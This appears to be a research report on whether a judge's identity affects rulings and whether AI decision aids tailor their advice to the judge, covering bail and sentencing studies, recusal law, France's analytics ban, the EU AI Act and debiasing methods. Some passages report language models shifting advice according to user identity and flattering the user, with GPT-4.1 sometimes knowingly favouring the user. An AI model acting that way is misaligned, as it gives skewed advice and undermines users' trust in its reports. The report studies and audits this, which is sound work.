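In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomized whether the judge saw a risk score when deciding on what terms to release an arrested person before trial. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, is calculated from the person's age and criminal history. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyzed 1,891 cases and found that seeing the score had little overall effect on decisions. However, it may have led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky.

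In a later analysis of the same experiment, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the score did not make judges' decisions to require cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made those decisions less accurate.

Judges in Virginia paid more attention to risk scores. In 2002 the state introduced a score for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep the lowest-risk quarter of the offenders it covered out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how sentences changed, partly by comparing defendants just on either side of the cutoff for a low-risk score. These defendants are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff probably comes from the score.

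Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to rely on the scores less over time. This was partly because young defendants, who reoffend more, received high risk scores, while judges often saw their youth as a reason for leniency and overrode the scores. Judges therefore accepted the advice less when it conflicted with a principle they already held.

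The main comparisons in both places are between kinds of defendant, so they do not show whether older judges, women or members of a particular religion follow such advice more closely. The scores were also the same regardless of which judge saw them. A language model's advice can include reasons written for the reader, which might make it harder to dismiss than a number, or might give the judge more to disagree with.

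### From identity to ruling

None of these studies tests whether a language model tailors its advice to a real judge's identity and thereby changes the judge's ruling. Kearney and colleagues measured a change in answers but did not study judges, while the research in Wisconsin and Virginia involved no tailored advice. Liu and Li come closest, since they observed judges working with a language model and ran an experiment with real judges, but their theory concerns a judge's existing beliefs about a case, regardless of the judge's age, gender or religion.

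Multiplying the separate results gives a rough idea of what such a study might find:

change in ruling ≈ *r* × (*A*₁ − *A*₀)

*A*₁ is the system's advice when it has information about the judge's identity, *A*₀ is its advice without that information, and *r* is how far the judge moves towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). If information about the judge's age added six months to a recommended sentence and judges typically moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, the actual sentence would be a month and a half longer.

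The shortcut assumes that *r* is the same for all advice, and the Virginia results make that doubtful. Suppose a judge who favors longer sentences moves half of the way towards advice that fits her leaning but only a tenth of the way towards advice that does not. Advice to add six months would then lengthen the sentence by three months, while advice to cut six months would shorten it by about 18 days. A system that flatters the judge will mostly give advice that fits her leaning, so an average *r* taken from neutral advice would understate the effect.

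A direct experiment would give many judges the same case file and a memo from a language model. Researchers would randomly assign each judge a memo written with the judge's own profile, another judge's profile or no profile. If rulings differed between the first and third groups, the profile would have changed them. The second group would show whether judges respond to a memo that suits them or to any memo with more personal detail. In *Judges in the Lab*, 299 judges decided the same appeal, so researchers can recruit enough judges for a first attempt.

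The researchers would also need to record each judge's view of the case before the memo arrives. Otherwise they could not distinguish judges the memo persuaded from judges who already agreed with it. But stating a view first may make a judge slower to change it. The researchers could ask only half of the judges, chosen at random, and check whether asking alters the rulings.

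## What the law says about a judge's identity and about AI in court

Courts usually consider whether a judge's identity matters when a party asks for recusal, which means that the judge steps aside because of a possible conflict of interest or bias. US federal courts have refused to treat a judge's race, sex or religion as a source of bias that would, on its own, let a party demand a different judge.

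### Why race or sex alone is no ground for recusal

In 1974, twelve Black plaintiffs were suing a union of operating engineers and two contractors' associations for racial discrimination. The defendants asked the judge, A. Leon Higginbotham, to withdraw from the case. He had told a conference of Black historians that they should not rely exclusively on the federal courts to improve race relations. Under the statute the defendants used, a judge must accept the alleged facts as true and decide only whether they would amount to personal bias.

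Higginbotham (1974), in *Commonwealth of Pa. v. Local U. 542, Int. U. of Op. Eng*, rejected the defendants' argument that he would be biased. His speech had mentioned neither the parties nor the case, and he held that a judge's background and associations do not show hostility to a party. He also said the argument implied a double standard, because white judges had always discussed human rights in public and then heard human rights cases. Justice Felix Frankfurter had also helped draft a federal labor statute and later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in a leading case about it.

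A year later a woman sued the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell for sex discrimination after it turned her down for a job. The firm wanted Judge Constance Baker Motley off the case, mainly because of her rulings on procedure, but also because she was a woman who had represented Black victims of discrimination as a lawyer. In *Blank v. Sullivan & Cromwell*, Motley (1975) replied that if sex, race or background were enough to disqualify a judge, no judge on her court could hear the case, since all of them were attorneys and "of a sex". She added that she had ruled against plaintiffs in civil rights cases before.

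Motley's point is that every judge has the kind of attribute in question. A man hearing a sex discrimination case also has a sex, and a rule that removed only women would treat being male as neutral. The same reasoning should apply to age, although none of these rulings concerned it.

The 2011 ruling in Perry dealt with a harder version of the problem. Judge Vaughn Walker had struck down Proposition 8, the California measure that limited marriage to a man and a woman. After he retired, he told a reporter that he was gay and had been with his partner for ten years. The measure's supporters asked the court to set aside his judgment. They argued that a judge in a long-term same-sex relationship might want to marry, and so stood to gain from his own ruling. They said they did not object to a gay judge as such.

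Chief Judge James Ware, who had taken over the case, rejected this in the *Order Denying Defendant-Intervenors' Motion to Vacate Judgment* (United States District Court for the Northern District of California, 2011). One of the two relevant grounds for recusal under federal law is that the judge has an interest that the outcome "could substantially affect". Ware found that any benefit to Walker was speculative and no different from the benefit to other members of the public. He reasoned that a contrary rule would force minority judges out of most civil rights cases. It would also require courts to determine how much a judge wanted to marry, which they cannot do reliably.

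The other situation is where someone might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. Ware held that being in a relationship does not imply that a judge wants to marry so much that the judge could not be fair. The federal appeals court for the region agreed in February 2012, according to the case history in *Hollingsworth v. Perry*. The US Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision in 2013 because the measure's sponsors had no right to appeal, so Ware's order has only the authority of a trial court's ruling.

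Ware also relied on an earlier case in which an abortion clinic suing protesters had objected to a Catholic judge on the appeals panel. The court refused to make recusal depend on how fervently a judge held religious beliefs, which no court could measure.

### What does count as bias

Parties do sometimes succeed in challenging a judge, but the successful cases depend on what the judge said or did, or on the judge's ties to particular people. Higginbotham discusses a First World War espionage case against German-American defendants in which the judge had said of German-Americans that "their hearts are reeking with disloyalty". The Supreme Court found the allegation sufficient for disqualification. Ware mentions a criminal trial whose judge was close friends with the government's lawyer and went on holiday with him right after the trial. The appeals court held that the judge should have told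 the parties.

These rulings establish that courts may not presume that a judge's identity affects decisions, not that it has no effect. Ware said explicitly that the "reasonable person" in the recusal test is a legal construction and not the average member of the public, so an opinion poll could not settle what that person would think. Presumably a regression could not either. In India, male judges acquit slightly less often than female judges, but a defendant could not use that average to show that a particular male judge was biased.

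In the recusal cases, courts treat male and female judges as equally entitled to decide the same case, and nothing in the law prescribes a different sentence depending on the judge's gender. A model that changes a prison term when the case file says the judge is a woman therefore gives the judge's gender a significance it does not have under those cases, even if the model is reproducing a real difference in how male and female judges sentence.

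### Life experience in the Canadian courts

A judge's identity differs from what the judge has learned from living with it. The leading case on this distinction is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. R.D.S.* (1997), also known as *R. v. S. (R.D.)*. The police had charged a Black teenager in Nova Scotia with assaulting an officer, and he and the officer were the only witnesses. The teenager testified that he came across the officer arresting his cousin, and that when he asked whether he should call his cousin's mother, the officer put him in a choke hold.

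The trial judge, Corrine Sparks, who was also Black, believed the boy and acquitted him. When the prosecutor argued that there was no reason to doubt the officer, Sparks answered that police officers had been known to mislead the court and to overreact to people who were not white, and that this officer had probably overreacted too. She had no evidence that the officer was racist. Two lower courts found that her remarks created a reasonable apprehension of bias. Under this Canadian test, the question is whether a reasonable, informed person would see a real likelihood that the judge had not decided fairly.

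The Supreme Court restored the acquittal by six votes to three, but the six did not agree about the remarks.

| Judges | View of the remarks |
|---|---|
| L'Heureux-Dubé, McLachlin, La Forest, Gonthier | A proper recognition of the local context |
| Cory, Iacobucci | Unfortunate and unnecessary, but not enough to show bias |
| Major, Lamer, Sopinka (dissenting) | A stereotype of police officers, applied without evidence |

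All three groups accepted that judges may draw on experience. Slaw's *Revisiting R v. S. (R.D.), 1997* quotes even the dissent calling experience an important ingredient in understanding behavior and assessing witnesses. They disagreed about how closely a general belief has to be tied to the evidence. Justice Major said that "life experience is not a substitute for evidence". Justice Cory allowed judges to use common sense and personal experience, but warned that a generalization not linked to the witness raises the suspicion that the judge had decided in advance. He also said that nobody could accuse Sparks of bias simply because she was Black and had raised the possibility of discrimination.

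Devlin and Pothier (2018), in *Redressing the Imbalances*, criticize the dissent for treating evidence and generalizations as opposites. They argue that judges cannot interpret testimony without some general beliefs about how people behave, and that ignoring race puts too much confidence in "colour blindness". They also have reservations about the majority. Pothier was one of the boy's lawyers, so she is not a detached critic.

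The case offers the best legal argument that a judge's background can properly matter. Sparks knew something about relations between the police and Black residents of Halifax, and four judges thought this knowledge helped her understand the testimony. A case-file statement such as "Presiding judge belongs to an ethnic minority" gives a model a category, but no experience and no connection to any witness. If the model then imposes a longer sentence, it is relying on a generalization about the judge, which is further from the evidence than the generalization about police officers that divided the court.

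### France's restriction on analyzing judges

Recusal law protects judges from inferences based on their identity. France goes further by making it a crime to draw some inferences from their decisions. This ban is in Article 33 of the justice reform law of March 2019, which also provides for free online publication of court decisions. Published decisions normally include the judges' names, and legislators worried about how companies would use them.

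*Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) proposed the text that became the ban. In translation, it bars anyone from reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analyzing, comparing or predicting "their actual or supposed ...". The widely quoted English version in ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* omits "comparing", the verb that most directly describes research on differences between judges.

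The maximum penalty, five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, comes from the existing offence of collecting personal data unfairly. Terlier and colleagues gave two examples of what they wanted to prevent. One was a ranking that showed one judge to be more punitive than another. The other was a finding that a judge sided with female claimants more often than with male ones. Economists measure something close to this when they look for in-group effects.

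Members of parliament challenged the ban before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect. They argued that better knowledge of how judges decide would make litigants more equal, and that the ban therefore violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial. The Council upheld the ban on 21 March 2019. It reasoned that parliament wanted to stop people from profiling judges, which could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing their court strategically. It also found that the ban drew no unjustified distinction between litigants and left the procedure fair.

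The Council's answer on equality is rather brief. A large law firm that appears before the same judges every month will learn their habits without a database. A person with a single case will not, so a ban on published analysis leaves the firm's advantage in place.

Academics objected on other grounds. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) describes the ban as a violation of free expression and an affront to academic freedom. It calls France the first country to explicitly ban research on individual judges' behavior. A machine-learning study that found large differences between judges in asylum cases helped to trigger the law, but on the post's reading the ban also covers a law professor who traces one judge's reasoning through a series of opinions.

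The ban has defenders among people who analyze court data. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, written under the name pommedeterresautee by a developer of the French court-data project SupraLegem, reports that the official inquiry before the law saw profiling and scoring as the main danger. The developer had told the inquiry that judges' names added nothing to his project's analysis. That may be true of a tool that predicts outcomes from the facts, but it cannot be true of research into whether the judge makes a difference, because researchers have to know which rulings belong to the same judge.

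The ban's effect on this kind of research is uncertain. The code names in Zambrano's study keep readers from identifying the judges, but someone must first use the real names to sort the rulings, and the ban contains no exception for research. It is also unclear whether the ban covers studies of groups. A French version of Ash and colleagues' Indian study would still reuse judges' names to analyze how they decide, even though it would not rank individuals.

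A French judges' union, USM (2025), has asked for more protection. It wants the courts to remove the names of all judges and clerks from published decisions in every area of law, as Luxembourg does. At present a court may hide a name only case by case and for a particular reason. An article in a 2026 criminal justice bill would have made removal systematic, but the National Assembly adopted amendments that June to delete it. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, argued that anonymous decisions would be harder to understand and analyze. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, emphasized that open court data serves the public interest.

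The Constitutional Council described the ban as concerning names in decisions that the courts publish online. The ban is aimed at outsiders who study judges. A decision aid that identifies a judge from a login and adjusts its advice to that judge raises a different problem, which the French parliament does not seem to have considered.

### The EU AI Act

The list of high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The preamble excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, and states that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

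The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start for this category until 2 December 2027 at the latest. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to make that date fixed. Courts and suppliers can confirm the date in the current consolidated text.

No provision mentions bias that arises from the judge's identity. Article 10 comes closest, because it requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and it does not specify whose characteristics must cause the bias. If a defendant received a longer prison sentence because the judge was Muslim, that could affect the defendant's right to a fair trial. A developer could therefore reasonably check for such bias, although no provision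 explicitly requires it.

Other parts of the Act focus on the parties. Article 13 requires instructions that describe, where appropriate, how well a system performs for the groups "on which the system is intended to be used", which in a criminal court means defendants. The Act treats the judge mainly as the system's supervisor. Article 14 requires a design that helps supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Judges can have this bias whatever their age, gender or religion.

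Under Article 6, a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The text does not limit profiling to the parties in a case, so a research tool that profiled the judge's preferences might lose an exemption that an otherwise identical tool could claim.

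### Guidance for courts

Guidance for judges on AI is mostly about accuracy, confidentiality and responsibility, and any discussion of bias concerns the parties or the training data.

The October 2025 version of the UK Judiciary's AI guidance warns that AI output will "inevitably reflect errors and biases in its training data". It refers judges to the Equal Treatment Bench Book, their handbook on treating people in court fairly. The warning covers a stereotype about female judges that a model learned in training. But the guidance does not say that a chatbot's answer could depend on information it has or infers about the judge using it.

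In July 2025, a task force of the Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on AI to the federal courts. The Office's director, Robert Conrad, outlined the guidance that October in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. It permits the use of AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and directs users to check all AI output. Conrad's outline includes no provision on the judge's identity. Checking would catch an invented precedent, but a judge who receives only one version of a memo cannot tell whether the AI would have given a colleague a different one.

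China's Supreme People's Court published opinions on judicial AI in December 2022, stating that AI may not decide cases in place of judges and that its results are for reference only. The opinions also require AI products to be free of discrimination and prejudice, but do not specify whether this includes prejudice connected with the judge. They encourage using AI to warn when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases. Such a warning could expose a judge whose sentences were unusual for any reason, including the judge's identity. The warning would be less useful if the model that drafted the sentence had also shifted the sentences in the similar cases.

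In December 2025, UNESCO issued guidelines for the use of AI in courts and tribunals. Their fifteen principles include human rights, transparency, auditability and human oversight. Non-discrimination falls under human rights, and none of the principles is specifically about the judge's characteristics. Auditability is the most useful principle for checking whether a system's output changes with the judge, since an auditor with access to the system could submit the same file under different judges' accounts and compare the results.

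The Council of Europe's main text for courts is the ethical charter that its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted in 2018. The charter's second principle is to prevent discrimination "between individuals or groups of individuals", which in context means the people a decision affects. The study attached to the charter discusses judges, but in that discussion the concern is whether publishing their names would let others profile them, the same worry that led to the French ban. The Council's 2024 framework convention on AI adds duties to respect equality and to protect judicial independence. A system that nudged each judge towards the decision it predicted for someone of the judge's age or religion could arguably threaten both, though the convention does not mention this possibility.

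## Should a decision aid know who the judge is?

A court that buys or builds a decision aid has to choose what information the system may receive about the judge who uses it. The court can aim for a system that is identity-blind (it never receives the judge's identity), identity-invariant (its advice does not change with that identity), or both.

| | Same advice for every judge | Advice varies with the judge |
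|---|---|---|
| Receives the identity | Has the judge's name but does not use it | Recommends shorter sentences to women |
| Does not receive it | Works only from the case file | Infers gender from earlier drafts |

A system can therefore have either property without the other. Yan and colleagues showed how a blind system can fail to be invariant. They tested film recommendations from five models, and cues that never named a user's race, gender or age significantly changed each model's suggestions in four to seven of nine conditions. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child had a significant effect in all five models, but cues suggesting a White user had none in any of them. The models may treat users as White by default, or the White cues may have been weaker. Either way, if a court deleted judges' names but kept their chat histories, a decision aid could still change its advice for some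 judges and not others.

### The case for ignoring identity

The main argument against telling a decision aid who the judge is rests on the principle that courts should treat like cases alike. Suppose one judge would detain 40% of defendants before trial and another would detain 30% in comparable cases, and that each judge's rate moves a fifth of the way towards the rate the aid recommends. If the aid recommends 35% to both, their rates become 39% and 31%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. If it recommends each judge's own rate, the gap stays at 10. If it exaggerates the difference and recommends 45% and 25%, the gap grows to 12.

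Advice tailored to a judge's identity can also be unfair to the judge. A model that associates women with leniency may give a female judge weaker arguments for detention than it gives her male colleague, even if she is stricter than he is. She would have a worse research tool because of a stereotype, and no way of noticing.

Ignoring who the judge is does not remove a decision aid's own slant. Even without a profile, the models tested by Occhipinti and colleagues matched White and college-educated raters best. If a bail tool had a similar slant, it would give every judge the same slanted advice and pass any test of whether its advice changes with the judge. This is a good reason to test separately how the tool treats defendants, but a poor reason to tell it who the judge is, since a profile can move a model further from the group it names.

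Another objection is that uniform advice can spread one error across every court. Researchers call the use of a single algorithm throughout a field "algorithmic monoculture". *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) raises this concern about risk assessment and sentencing, where institutions that use the same algorithm all repeat its errors, even if it is more accurate than each alternative.

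Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that some common objections to monoculture fail. They concentrate on hiring, where critics fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. But this reply does not apply to criminal courts, which have no fixed number of acquittals. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when everyone above a fixed score succeeds, more people succeed if the algorithms differ. In court, the danger is greatest on appeal or in a second bail application, because a second court that uses the same tool as the first will probably receive the same mistaken advice.

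Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by the argument that different algorithms together contain more information than one. If three tools each gave the right advice 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time. Courts could keep this advantage and still give every judge the same advice by combining the three tools into one system, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical.

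Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A court that buys three leading models should therefore expect less than the 89.6% in the example.

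The monoculture objection is about how many different systems the courts use. Two courts could use different tools that each ignore the judge, although like cases might then receive different advice in different courts. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination is easier to find and remove when the results depend on one algorithm. A sensible compromise would be to give all trial judges the same tool and have appeals courts review its advice without using the tool themselves.

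### Private feedback on past rulings

Courts can use information about judges without putting it into the decision aid's advice. For example, they could privately show each judge how their past rulings compare with colleagues' rulings in similar cases. *Judges on the Benchmark* argues that judges receive little information about how their own sentencing contributes to differences between judges, and that regular comparisons could reduce those differences.

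Judges can also be wrong about their own record. The Brown Daily Herald's *Judges’ awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities* (2026) reports on a talk by Will Dobbie, a Harvard professor, who found that most judges misperceive the racial disparity in their own decisions to release defendants before trial.

The main objection comes from the same talk. According to Dobbie, telling judges about racial bias in their past release decisions did not change their behavior, contrary to earlier research. If so, a private report to a judge may not help defendants.

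One response is to give judges a stronger reason to act. Dobbie and Yang (2021) registered a Texas trial, *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, that combines private feedback with public report cards. *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York* describes a trial that uses only private feedback and personalized tips. Comparing the two could give a rough idea of whether publicity matters. But with public report cards, a judge may start ruling to please the people who read them, which is the risk that led France to restrict the profiling of judges.

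Private reports would be useful even if judges ignored them, because the court could use the same figures to find areas of law that need clearer guidance. But the reports should not treat every difference from colleagues as a mistake, because a judge who grants bail unusually often may be the only one applying the law correctly.

### A tool fitted to one judge

A more ambitious tool would learn a judge's settled approach from her past rulings. The law often allows a range of outcomes, and the judge, not a software company, has the authority to choose among them. The tool could draft what she would probably write, which would save her time and might help her decide similar cases consistently. Zambrano's models suggest that past rulings carry some information about how a particular judge will decide, while a label such as "female judge" carries much less.

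The tool cannot distinguish a judge's approach from a bias. If a judge has been too reluctant to let children live with their fathers, the tool would recommend against the next father, and the judge would probably agree. That ruling would become training data for the next version, so the judge and the tool would seem to confirm each other.

Designers could reduce this risk by fitting the tool only to the judge's working methods, such as the order in which she takes the issues and how she cites cases. She could publish these preferences so that lawyers could object to any that seemed unfair. Even a preference about method can affect the outcome, since a draft that always begins with the victim's injuries may make a long sentence seem more natural. The court should therefore run the same cases through the tool with and without the preferences and compare the recommendations.

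### A panel with different views

A system could use several simulated decision-makers instead of adapting to one judge. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a method for online moderation, where people often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. Its model predicts how each person who rated the training comments would rate a new one, whereas an ordinary classifier tends to learn the majority's view.

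A moderator then decides who should fill twelve seats, for example six women and six men. The system draws people with those characteristics from the training data, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median, so the result depends less on which individuals were drawn.

The system can also search for a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in membership that would reverse the decision. If group *k* has *p*ₖ seats and a predicted rating of *s*ₖ, and a comment counts as toxic when the average rating is above 1, the system looks for new seat numbers *q*ₖ that

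minimize Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)², subject to Σ*q*ₖ = 12 and Σ*q*ₖ*s*ₖ / 12 > 1.

Suppose six jurors are predicted to rate the comment 0.5 and the other six to rate it 1.4. The average is 0.95, so the comment stays up. If one seat moves from the first group to the second, the average rises to 1.025 and the comment comes down. In court, a result that depended on one seat would be a useful warning that the case is close.

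Gordon and colleagues modeled individuals because people in the same group often disagree. Predictions of a person's rating on a scale from 0 to 4 were off by 0.90 on average when the model had no information about the person. Giving the model the person's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also telling it which individual was rating reduced the error to 0.61. Group membership alone therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

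They also asked 18 online moderators to design juries. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original raters, and 14% of the classifications changed. Part of that change may come from the method rather than the juries' makeup, because the comparison was with an ordinary classifier, not a simulated jury that matched the original raters.

Later research on "pluralistic alignment", which tries to make AI reflect a range of views, has examined the same problem. Occhipinti and colleagues note that a model that reflects average preferences may not reflect those of particular groups.

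Courts would find it hard to build such a panel because few cases have rulings from more than a handful of judges. Without models of real judges, a court might tell one language model to answer as twelve different people, which could produce stereotypes and would repeat the model's errors twelve times. A vote also has less authority in law than in moderation, because a statute that forbids detention still applies if nine of the twelve simulated judges vote to detain.

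A more modest panel could avoid some of these problems if its members differed in legal approach instead of identity and gave the judge competing arguments without a verdict. One member might argue from precedent and another from the purpose of the statute. Designers would have to check that the members disagree, since GPT-4o reached the same result under all five of Fuller's legal philosophies. If every judge received the same panel, the design would also be identity-invariant.

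### Could a simulated panel replace diversity among judges?

People who want a more diverse judiciary have two main reasons. One is that judges with different backgrounds may make better decisions. The other is legitimacy, meaning that the public has good reason to accept the courts' authority.

*Can Racial Diversity among Judges Affect Sentencing Outcomes* supports the first reason. It argues that when more judges from racial minorities join a bench, racial disparities in felony sentencing fall because their colleagues start to behave differently, not because of the sentences the new judges give. A study that compared only the sentences of minority judges and their colleagues could miss this benefit. The Canadian case of R.D.S. suggests a more direct benefit, since four Supreme Court judges thought that Judge Sparks's awareness of local race relations had properly informed her view of the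 testimony.

Who the judge is can affect a court's legitimacy even when it doesn't affect the rulings. Male and female judges in Indian criminal courts acquitted at nearly the same rate, but a court with no women could still lose the trust of the people it judges. Many defendants in large American state courts deal with government mainly through the criminal justice system, which influences what they think of government and whether they take part in politics.

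A simulated panel could contribute a little to better decisions. It might suggest an innocent explanation for a defendant's behavior that the judge had not considered. It is less likely to reproduce the influence of colleagues, who meet every day, care what the others think of them and may have to defend a sentence to one another. It could do even less for legitimacy, because simulating a judge from a minority gives nobody in that minority any power. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which juries of platform members made moderation decisions seem more legitimate, but those jurors were real people.

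Valuing diversity among judges is in some tension with giving them all the same advice. If judges with different experience notice different things but all follow the tool, their experience no longer affects the outcome. A court could reduce this risk by asking judges to record a provisional view before they read the advice.

### Telling a model to ignore an attribute

The easiest remedy is to leave the judge's identity in the prompt and tell the model to ignore it. Similar instructions have had mostly discouraging results, though researchers have tested them mainly with the attributes of job applicants and other people affected by a decision.

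*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two small models on applicants whose names suggested their race. In hiring decisions, Gemma 2B had a bias score of 8.55 on a scale from 0 to 50. An instruction not to discriminate raised it to 20.34. Several other instructions lowered it to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. Similarly, a sentencing tool that recommended 60 months in every case would be perfectly invariant but useless.

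Larger models did better until the task became realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias in simple hiring tests when the prompt warned against it. When they added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. A court should therefore test a tool on full case files, with the same instructions its judges will use.

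Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how close such instructions bring a model to the answer it would give if it really lacked the information. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared the answers with those for a blind version, which mentioned neither. The figures below are average distances from the blind answer in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of "yes".

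| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer a version with them removed, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but every instruction also moved individual answers further from what the model said without information about the judge. Some of these distances may matter less than they seem, because a fall from 99.99% to 99.5% is a distance of almost 4 in log-odds and leaves the answer at "yes".

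Christian and Mazor had more success when a model could consult a fresh copy of itself that had not been told the person's race or gender. The models did not do this reliably on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted the copy in only 24% of cases, and Qwen usually left gendered pronouns in its requests. When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models mostly followed it, and their answers were closer to the blind answer than with no instruction.

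The blinded copy worked less well against sycophancy. In disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor take this as evidence that the model sometimes favors the user knowingly. The model could also be giving some weight to each of two conflicting signals. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic biased it against the user, so a judge who asked for frank advice might get an argument against whatever she had proposed.

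A decision aid seldom needs the judge's identity, so the simplest solution is to have ordinary software remove it before the request reaches any model. Hints of identity in the judge's writing are harder to remove, but editing the model's internal activity may help.

Karvonen and Marks did this by recording the average activity for two groups, such as men and women, and finding the direction in which the averages differ. If *u* is that direction, with length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along it, they replace each activity pattern *v* with

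*v*′ = *v* + (*b* − *v*·*u*)*u*.

The new pattern lies halfway between the groups in that direction and is unchanged in every other direction. The edit reduced bias to below 2.5% in every test and also worked when the only clue to race was the applicant's college. The edited models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by amounts ranging from less than 0.5% to 3.7%.

Such edits do not always transfer to new tasks. Nguyen and Tan reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, but changing the prompt's format could make their edit fail. Yan and colleagues found that removing one cue's signal often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, but whether this left other cues intact depended on the model and the attribute. To make such edits, a court also needs access to the model's internals, which suppliers of commercial models rarely give. All these experiments used models from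 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow instructions better, so a court should test its chosen remedy on its own system.

### What the system should receive and record

A court can begin by deciding which information reaches the model.

| Information | Give it to the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, title, pronouns, photograph | No | They can suggest gender, ethnicity or religion |
| Date of birth, year of appointment | No | They indicate age |
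| Saved memory and unrelated chats | No | They may reveal private life and opinions |
| Earlier drafts | Only if the task requires them | Their style and content can identify the judge |
| Court, type of case, applicable law | Yes | The correct answer may depend on them |

This will not make every judge anonymous. In a court with only one judge, the name of the court is enough.

The court still needs to know which judge received which advice, or nobody could later check whether the advice differed between judges. It can keep that information in a log that the model cannot read. The log should also contain the exact prompt, any retrieved documents, the model's version and settings, the advice, and the judge's final decision. Because such records would make it easy to profile judges, auditors should see code names instead of real names, and the court should have a clear legal basis for letting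 them use the records.

### An audit of 200 files

Suppose a court wants to know whether the judge's gender affects its bail tool's recommendation to release or detain. The court runs each of 200 past files through the tool three times, in random order and in separate sessions. Two runs use an account that describes the judge as male, and one uses an otherwise identical account that describes the judge as female. The results below are invented.

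| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| All three runs agree | 164 |
| Only the first male run differs | 6 |
| Only the second male run differs | 6 |
| Only the female run differs | 24 |

The two male runs disagree in 12 files (6%) because of the tool's ordinary variation, since nothing about the judge has changed. The first male run and the female run disagree in 30 files (15%). Without the repeated male run, the court might attribute all 30 changes to gender, when ordinary variation would produce about 12 of them.

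Chance is unlikely to explain the other 18. If gender made no difference, each of the three runs would be equally likely to be the one that differed, so the female run should differ in about 12 of the 36 files with any disagreement. It would differ in 24 or more only about once in 22,000 audits.

The court should also check which way the recommendations change. Suppose the run with a female judge recommends detention in 19 of the 24 files and release in 5, while the changes in the other 12 files cancel out. The tool then recommends detention for 14 more defendants when the judge is a woman, a difference of 7 percentage points with a margin of error of about 5 points.

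If the 24 files had split evenly, the average difference would be zero, but some defendants would still receive different advice because of the judge's gender. As Christian and Mazor argue about bias towards users, a mistake in one person's favor does not make up for a mistake against someone else. The court therefore needs separate limits on the average difference and the number of extra changes. It also needs a limit on ordinary variation, because a very erratic tool can hide an identity effect and is unfair even without one.

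Ideally the judge's gender would have no effect, but no audit can prove that the effect is exactly zero, so the court should choose a tolerance before it sees the results. Half a percentage point would be a reasonable limit for the average difference, since the gap between male and female judges in Indian acquittals was only 0.5 to 0.8 points, and a tool should not add a larger one. In a court with 10,000 bail decisions a year, even half a point means 50 different recommendations.

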